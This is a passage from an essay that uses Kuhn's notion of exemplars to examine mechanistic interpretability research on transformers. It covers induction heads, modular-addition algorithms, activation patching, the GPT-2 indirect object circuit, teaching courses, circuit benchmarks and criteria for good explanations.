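If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B after the next A. This rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorized. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score.

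"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers at many points in training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The gap in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall training curve. One-layer models showed neither the heads nor the improvement.

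The models' mistakes also changed as expected from the mechanism. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Still, two things can appear together without one causing the other. Perhaps models learn at this stage to combine layers in general, and induction heads are only one of the results. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching. A head normally compares the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier token. They mixed the key for token j with the key for the token before it:

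k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that access to the previous token was what the models had been missing, though larger models might also use other mechanisms.

The most direct test was to remove heads from trained models. In small models without neurons, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with neurons, removing these heads also greatly reduced in-context learning, but some of the loss could have come from neurons that rely on them. The team did not run this test on its large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how the researchers rated their own evidence.

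| Claim | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team also looked in large models for induction heads that do more than copy. In a 40-layer model, one head attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These heads may follow the same rule as literal copying heads, with "similar to A" in place of "A". But the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying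 random tokens, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies text literally, so it fits the definition of an induction head only loosely. A few chosen heads also can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

Induction heads are most useful as a source of puzzles. Researchers can ask what else contributes to in-context learning, how the more abstract heads work and whether other models build the same circuit. Olsson and colleagues already saw signs that GPT-2 has an alternative, in which a head finds the position of the earlier "Mrs" and moves one token forward. Their work also suggests the method of watching a circuit form during training instead of studying only the finished network. It sets a less demanding standard for solutions. The team wanted to make it normal to report indirect, inconclusive evidence, and its claim about large models relies on such evidence.

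### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition is a much smaller problem, which allowed a much fuller analysis. It is the arithmetic of clocks, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to solve new ones.

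There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose to almost 100%.

By then, the network was treating numbers as rotations. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes a point on a circle at the angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the remainder comes out automatically. The network carries this out in four steps:

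1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
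4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A smaller modulus shows why this works. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7. The sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. With w = 2πk/7, the possible answers get these scores:

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
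| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 7 is prime, that happens at these frequencies only when 9 − c is divisible by 7, so every row peaks at the right answer, c = 2. Wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at another, so adding the rows widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

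With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would leave almost no gap between the scores of the right answer and the closest wrong one. At k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and an answer off by one would total about −1.97.

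Nanda and colleagues found this structure throughout the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

Replacing parts of the network with the formula provided stronger evidence. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Substituting that expression for their real activations raised the prediction loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while keeping only those frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, above the roughly 4.73 (ln 113) expected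 from random guessing.

The solution also explained grokking. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers. Over the next 8,000 or so, the rotation circuit formed, while accuracy on new questions hardly changed. Then weight decay, the part of training that keeps weights small, removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new questions jumped. The network had therefore learned the general method well before that accuracy rose. But the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

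This exemplar sets the highest standard of the three because its explanation is a formula that can replace most of the network's parts with little or no loss. It also suggested puzzles of the same kind. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not every operation in modular arithmetic has a neat algorithm. Even fewer language tasks have one, which limits how far anyone can apply this standard.

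### The clock and the pizza

Even for modular addition, the rotation algorithm is not the only solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, including a standard one and one whose attention was fixed so that it didn't depend on the input. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and answered every question correctly. But one used the algorithm that Nanda's team had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and the other used a new algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

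The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1 all equal 1, and the halfway points of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line the halfway point is closest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The same weakness appears in the formula for the Pizza's scores:

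|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network compensated by using several circles with different spacing. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

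When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They found that this is likely because the Clock has to multiply one input by another, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily produce. As they gradually strengthened attention across a series of networks, the algorithm switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

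Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. These percentages don't describe ordinary transformers, because the researchers weakened attention in many of the networks.

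This result doesn't contradict Nanda's analysis of his own network, but weakens the case for universality. Networks can learn different algorithms from the same data, even when their embeddings look alike. A researcher who finds numbers arranged in a circle in a new network can reuse Nanda's methods but has to check how the network uses the circle.

### Activation patching

In a language model, nobody can start from a known formula. Researchers usually start by finding out which parts of the model matter, and their main tool is activation patching, which means replacing an activation with one from another run to see whether the output depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The procedure is:

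1. Run the model on the Louvre sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence, but at one place in the network overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. See how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change.
4. Repeat this for every place of interest.

Suppose that "Rome" normally scores 4 points higher than "Paris" on the Colosseum sentence and 4 points lower on the Louvre sentence. If a patch to the Colosseum run leaves "Rome" 1 point lower than "Paris", it has moved the score difference by 5 of the 8 points between the two runs. The patched location therefore carries much of the information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

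The method reveals only what differs between the two sentences. Both are in English and both ask for a location, so this pair can't show where the model represents the language or the type of question. To find where it represents the language, a researcher could patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead. Switching off an activation is less precise, because it disturbs everything the activation represents.

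A recent example is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which gave a 13-billion-parameter model prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the correct next word is "linguist". Patching worked at the subject word in early layers and at the last word of the prompt in late layers. This suggests that the model first holds the answer where it appears in the text and later moves it to where it makes the prediction.

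The direction of a patch matters too. Putting an activation from a normal run into a spoiled one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer, while putting a spoiled activation into a normal run tests whether the model needs it. These tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one is enough, but spoiling one has no effect. If the job needs both heads, spoiling either does damage, but restoring only one doesn't help.

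Researchers also have to choose how to measure the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends using the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, because measuring probabilities can miss parts of the model that work against the right answer. It also suggests that changing different words in a sentence may lead researchers to different parts of the network.

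### Who got the drink

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a form of patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of them, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one. The average lead was 3.56 points, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The task is easy to score because the answer is a single token, which is one reason *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it.

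A simple way to get the right answer is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice and output the one that is left. To see whether GPT-2 small does this, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces only what one attention head sends directly to a chosen target. They took the replacement activations from versions of the sentence with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They started at the output and worked backwards.

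Patching the paths from each head to the output showed that three heads contributed most to Mary's lead. These heads attended mainly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name mover heads.

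The team then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They found four earlier heads that influence this attention. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Tracing the inputs of these four heads, they found others that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Where the heads act | What they do |
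|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token heads | Word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Use that record to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Last word | Pass on the signal, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
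| Name mover heads | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Last word | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The signal contains both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the greater effect. The signal therefore mostly steers the heads' attention away from a position rather than a name. Induction heads were known until then for continuing patterns, but in this circuit they help to mark a position, a role that their usual function didn't reveal.

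Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary's name too should cause errors. When they added "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated John's name instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but both results fit their account well.

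### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues also proposed three general tests, which are probably the most reusable part of the study. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit does the task about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score.

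An incomplete explanation can easily pass this test. A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers differed from the full model by only 0.1, so by this measure it was better than the more complete circuit. Leaving out heads that lower the right answer's score can offset the absence of heads that raise it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

The backup heads cause a similar difficulty. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with spare parts. A researcher who removed the name movers and looked only at the answer would conclude that they hardly matter.

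**Completeness** is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one. Either would be faithful, but remove it from both the explanation and the model, and the explanation has nothing left while the model still works. A complete circuit should therefore behave like the model after any set of its heads K has been removed:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

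There are too many sets to try them all. The circuit passed when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But it failed the hardest version of the test, in which they searched for the most damaging set by adding one head at a time and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The sets this search found usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them.

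**Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. For each head, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C without K and the head) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K.

Each of the 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the original lead. This is a low bar, but it shows that none was included by mistake.

The team left the blocks of neurons running in all of these tests, so the tests don't cover them. When all the blocks after the first layer were removed, the model could not do the task at all. The circuit therefore describes only part of how the model answers, namely how information about names moves between words.

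The analysis nevertheless performs all three functions of an exemplar by giving researchers a method, a standard and puzzles. The method is to trace a behaviour backwards with patches, and the standard is the three tests. The circuit does not fully meet that standard, whereas the worked answer to a textbook physics problem meets the standard that students learn from it. The shortfall raises puzzles, such as what the unexplained sets of heads do and why models have backups. Model size is another source of puzzles. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

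## How exemplars are taught, copied and checked

A solved circuit becomes an exemplar only if newcomers learn by redoing it and researchers model new solutions on it. The analysis of indirect object identification, the task of working out who got the drink, has gone furthest in this direction. Researchers now use the task in courses, software guides and benchmarks.

### Learning by rebuilding

ARENA is a programming course for people who want to do AI safety research. In its interpretability chapter, learners rebuild published results in code. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how the exercises on the indirect object circuit and the toy model of superposition were made. The developer first replicated the main results of each paper, mostly over one intense weekend, then divided the code into exercises that each test one idea. The developer often added hints at points where they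 had got stuck themselves. For the indirect object circuit, learners start with the simplest kind of path patching, from one part of the model to the final residual stream.

Other solved problems have become exercises. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) has a companion set of exercises in which readers write out the weights of an attention head by hand. In *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders*, learners train autoencoders on the toy model until the autoencoders recover all five of its features. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, one learner describes looking for induction heads as an exercise, which took about eight hours, mostly spent on ARENA material.

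Shared software makes exemplars much easier to teach, copy and check. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets users read and overwrite a model's activations with a few lines of code. Its demonstration covers the indirect object task and includes a note that it is less rigorous than the original study. On the website Neuronpedia, people can build and inspect attribution graphs without programming the method themselves.

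Rebuilding a known result with hints is still easier than seeing that a new problem resembles an old one, which is the skill Kuhn had in mind. ARENA's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* come closer to exercising that skill. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, copied the format in *Mech Interp Puzzles*, where the solver receives a small trained network and has to work out its algorithm. One of these networks counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. Nanda's list of open problems for beginners has similar tasks, such as modular subtraction, and he compares some of them to his work on modular addition.

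But the exemplars are changing quickly. In early 2026, *New ARENA material* announced exercises in which learners build attribution graphs from scratch, replicate a study of how models represent true and false statements, and work out why a steering experiment failed. Nanda still recommends learning activation patching, but he now advises against new research on toy arithmetic networks, including his own, and sets a high bar for work on new circuits made of attention heads. He thinks researchers who found such a circuit often could not take the work further, because its parts had no single clear meaning.

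An exemplar can still be taught after research on it has ended, as the inclined plane is in physics. But ARENA's developer prefers exercises on active research, so the old circuits may be dropped from the course before they become permanent textbook problems. Nanda's complaint is more serious, because an exemplar is supposed to lead to new puzzles.

### The drink circuit in a second task

The best evidence that the indirect object circuit led to further findings comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found the circuit again in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the original model, GPT-2 small. The match was close but not exact. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, while the one in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score.

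The next task looks quite different. The prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium solves this in much the same way. Some heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where "content gatherer" heads steer the mover heads towards the right object. In the drink sentences, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name.

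Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78%) mattered in both. Merullo and colleagues admit they have no exact way to measure overlap. But circuits do not always overlap, since one that other researchers found in GPT-2 small for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours listed. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

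The higher accuracy proves little by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the indirect object circuit predicts. The researchers used an old solution to understand and repair a new one, much as Huygens used Galileo's pendulum.

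How far such reuse extends is unclear. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a study that changed the wording of the indirect object prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with some extra connections. The paper warns against assuming either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't, and notes that two tasks with the same kind of answer may share only the machinery for giving that answer. This may be true of the names and colours tasks, because both require the model to copy a word from a list.

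Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small transformers on a symbolic version of the indirect object identification task. A single layer with two heads was enough to solve it. The 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the task may therefore reflect the many other things a language model has to do more than the difficulty of the task itself.

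### Known circuits as a standard

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search and judged their method by whether it recovered circuits that people had already found. This made the known circuits a standard for testing new methods, which is one of the uses of an exemplar.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a public benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They chose two of its four tasks, identifying indirect objects and arithmetic, because researchers had already studied them heavily. The other two are multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and about school science, which they chose because researchers had studied them less. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

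One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and each circuit gets a faithfulness score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the right answer's lead over the answer that would be right for an altered prompt. C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated, meaning switched off or overwritten. A circuit that behaves like the whole network has f = 1.

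Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and Mueller and colleagues give each goal its own score. The first is the area under f across all circuit sizes, which rewards circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, and for names in Gemma-2 the best method reached 3.20 because its circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model did. The second is the average distance between f and 1, which penalizes circuits for doing either better or worse than the model. Lower is better on this score, which is the relevant one for explaining the model.

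That distance can give a good score to a method that fails completely on the smallest circuits, the ones a person might hope to read. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing when they contain up to 2% of the connections and everything from 5% on. The distance is 1 up to 2% and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 5%, so the score is 0.02 + 0.03/2 = 0.035, far better than the 0.75 or so that random circuits get.

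The other half of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a particular variable inside a model. For addition, the variable is whether to carry the one. While the model computes 17 + 25, a researcher replaces its supposed "carry" features with those from 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If the features are the right ones, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best result was 65% in Llama-3.1 and 44% in Gemma-2. Either the methods missed the variable or, as is apparently true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models don't add by carrying.

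Methods that learn a direction using labelled variables did best overall in this half. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain numbers in an activation. For example, researchers used the easier science questions to look for the part of Llama-3.1 that records the position of the right answer. Averaged over layers, learned directions succeeded 74% of the time, plain numbers 69% and autoencoder features 55%.

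### What a circuit's score depends on

Researchers test a circuit by altering the rest of the network, which they can do in several ways. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that circuit scores depend on the method used.

Suppose the correct name leads by 4 points, 3 from the circuit and 1 from a head outside it. On a sentence with the names swapped, the circuit and the head each contribute the same amount in the opposite direction, so their average contributions are zero. If the researcher replaces the outside head's activation with its average, the lead is 3, or 75% of the original. If the researcher instead uses the head's activation from the swapped sentence, the lead with the same circuit is 3 − 1 = 2, or 50%.

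The formula for f removes the discrepancy in this example. With averages, m(∅) is 0 and f = 3/4. With swapped activations, m(∅) is −4 and f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), which is also 3/4. But the two values match exactly only because the contributions here add up, whereas in a real network they interact.

The choice of altered prompt also matters. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. There may therefore be a somewhat different indirect object circuit for each comparison, a problem physics students don't face when they solve the pendulum.

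The benchmark's results show how much can depend on such choices. The first two columns of the table give the distance from the model's behaviour on the indirect object task, so lower is better. The last column uses a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better and guessing would give about 0.5.

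| Method for ranking connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Network with a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Quick estimate, using averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Quick estimate, using altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Estimate in several steps, using altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

On GPT-2 small, the quick estimate seems about ten times better with altered prompts than with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected altered prompts to have some advantage because they also used them to score the circuits. On the network whose circuit they knew, averages did slightly better. Patching each connection separately was the best method on GPT-2 small but worse than guessing on the network with the known circuit. The researchers used fewer examples for that method because it is slow,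 and it misses effects that appear only when several connections change together.

Results from one artificial network can't show which method is best, but the table gives good reason to doubt that a method that does well on the field's most popular example has found the true circuit, even in that example.

A competition later in 2025 added to the doubt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on four teams that tried to improve on the benchmark's results. On the indirect object task, where lower scores are better, one team's method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, as good as any, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Another team noticed that some connections seemed to help the model on one sample of prompts and hurt it on another from the same task. When they filtered out these connections, their circuits often matched the model better. But on one set of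 multiple-choice questions their method scored 0.45, worse than an older method's 0.09.

None of this shows that Wang and colleagues misdescribed the main heads, which Merullo and colleagues found again in a larger model. It is much less certain which components belong to the circuit, and any claim that rests on a difference of a few points in faithfulness is just as uncertain. The indirect object circuit is therefore a better exemplar of how to investigate a model than of a correct result.

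### Do university researchers learn from the same examples?

Kuhn thought that differences in exemplars, more than in the other components, give scientific communities their fine structure. People who study the insides of language models include university researchers in language processing and a newer community that grew up around Anthropic and AI safety. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe that popular tutorials from the newer community often start with papers from 2021 or 2022, which leaves out years of earlier work on language models.

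Nanda, for example, credited activation patching to a 2022 study of where models store facts, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Kuhn noticed that science textbooks routinely shorten history in this way, so leaving out earlier work doesn't show that a field is immature. The omissions cause more trouble in interpretability because the researchers whose work the tutorials leave out are still active and complain that newcomers reinvent their tools.

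University courses also start from different examples. Bau Lab's *Week 0*, which opens a 2026 course, begins with a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Researchers removed each of its 9,000 style neurons in turn and found one that switches the lamps on and off in many pictures. The course then moves to the 2022 study of stored facts and then to function vectors. Researchers take a function vector, which is an activation, from a prompt full of antonyms and insert it into an unrelated prompt. Given "The word 'fast' means", the model then continues with "slow".

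The same course lists the 2021 framework for transformer circuits among its supplementary readings. *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), a lecture for a course on language processing, relies mainly on Anthropic's work, including induction heads and sparse autoencoders. University research is also taught outside universities, since ARENA has exercises on function vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by contributors from companies and universities, draws on examples from both.

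The two communities therefore resemble Kuhn's solid-state and field physicists, who share only elementary examples. Both use activation patching, induction heads and the indirect object circuit, but beyond these their students learn to admire different things. MAIA's *Week 6*, part of a course by a student group at MIT, presents Anthropic's attribution graphs as the way to find out how leading models work. A student at Northeastern is more likely to look for a single neuron or vector that can be moved from one context to another.

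## Values, what counts as a good explanation and whether it must be useful

Researchers who learn from different examples can still agree on what makes an explanation good. Kuhn thought scientists share values more widely than they share formulas or models. Interpretability researchers agree on most of the standards, but they disagree about how to measure them, and much more about whether an explanation has to be useful.

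### What an explanation has to do

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out minimum requirements for an explanation. It must be about the network itself and not, say, the procedure that picks words from the network's output probabilities. It must also refer to real things inside the network, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could prove false.

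An explanation should also be faithful, which can mean two things. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if it also gets the intermediate steps right, so that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the real ones. For example, someone who used the Clock algorithm to explain a network that uses the Pizza algorithm would predict every sum correctly but be wrong about how the network adds.

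Researchers check the intermediate steps by intervening. They divide the network's activations into groups, match each group to a variable in a simple model of the task, and see whether changing the group has the effect the simple model predicts. One benchmark test does this by replacing the "carry" signal in one addition with the carry signal from another.

Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of it, which are the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the complexity of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation with three entries from a dictionary of 1,024, and another does so with two entries from a dictionary of 1,048,576. The second uses fewer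 entries, but naming an entry takes 20 bits in the large dictionary and only 10 in the small one. If recording each entry's strength takes another 6 bits, the second description is longer, at 2 × 26 = 52 bits compared with 3 × 16 = 48 for the first.

Ayonrinde had earlier proposed judging autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this change prevents unwanted feature splitting and gives researchers a principled way to choose dictionary size.

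A short description can still be unintelligible, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also need to assume that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

### The neglected virtues

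*Evaluating Explanations* asks which of two competing explanations a researcher should prefer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which combines Kuhn's five criteria with ideas from three other accounts of explanation. They separate virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from values, which are whatever scientists prize. They also define most of the virtues mathematically so that different people will measure them the same way. Kuhn would have doubted that this could settle disputes, because he thought no algorithm could determine everyone's choice between theories.

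Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods: clustering inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis, and compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network. They find that researchers often neglect four virtues.

- **Simplicity.** Autoencoders and circuits both aim for it, but the field has no agreed measure.
- **Unification.** A good explanation connects many possible observations.
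- **Co-explanation.** It also connects the observations that researchers have actually made.
- **Nomological principles.** It appeals to general laws about neural networks.

Co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an explanation gives to all the observations together and the product of the probabilities it gives to each one separately. Suppose an explanation leaves a 50% chance that a model will develop an induction head, and implies that the model can do two particular tasks if and only if it has one. Each ability then has a probability of ½, and so does having both, whereas two independent abilities would have a joint probability of only ¼. The explanation's co-explanation score for linking them is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

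Circuit analysis does well on causes but badly on the last three virtues, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few laws about which circuits a network will contain. Some of the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders use have little effect on the model's output, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary whenever it fits badly, so the explanation is easy to adjust after the fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

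The ratings are their own judgements, and the one for circuits is a little harsh. Merullo and colleagues found much of the drink circuit again in a task about coloured objects, and so explained two behaviours with the same parts. Such cases are rare, though. The complaint about laws is fair, because the sum of directions describes how a network might represent features but doesn't predict which features it will have.

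### When the standards conflict

An explanation can usually become more accurate by becoming more complicated. For example, the model predicted text noticeably worse when it ran on only the weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues identified as necessary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a formula that puts accuracy and simplicity on one scale:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term measures how well explanation E predicts the data, and k(E) is the complexity of E. They call an explanation hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this total.

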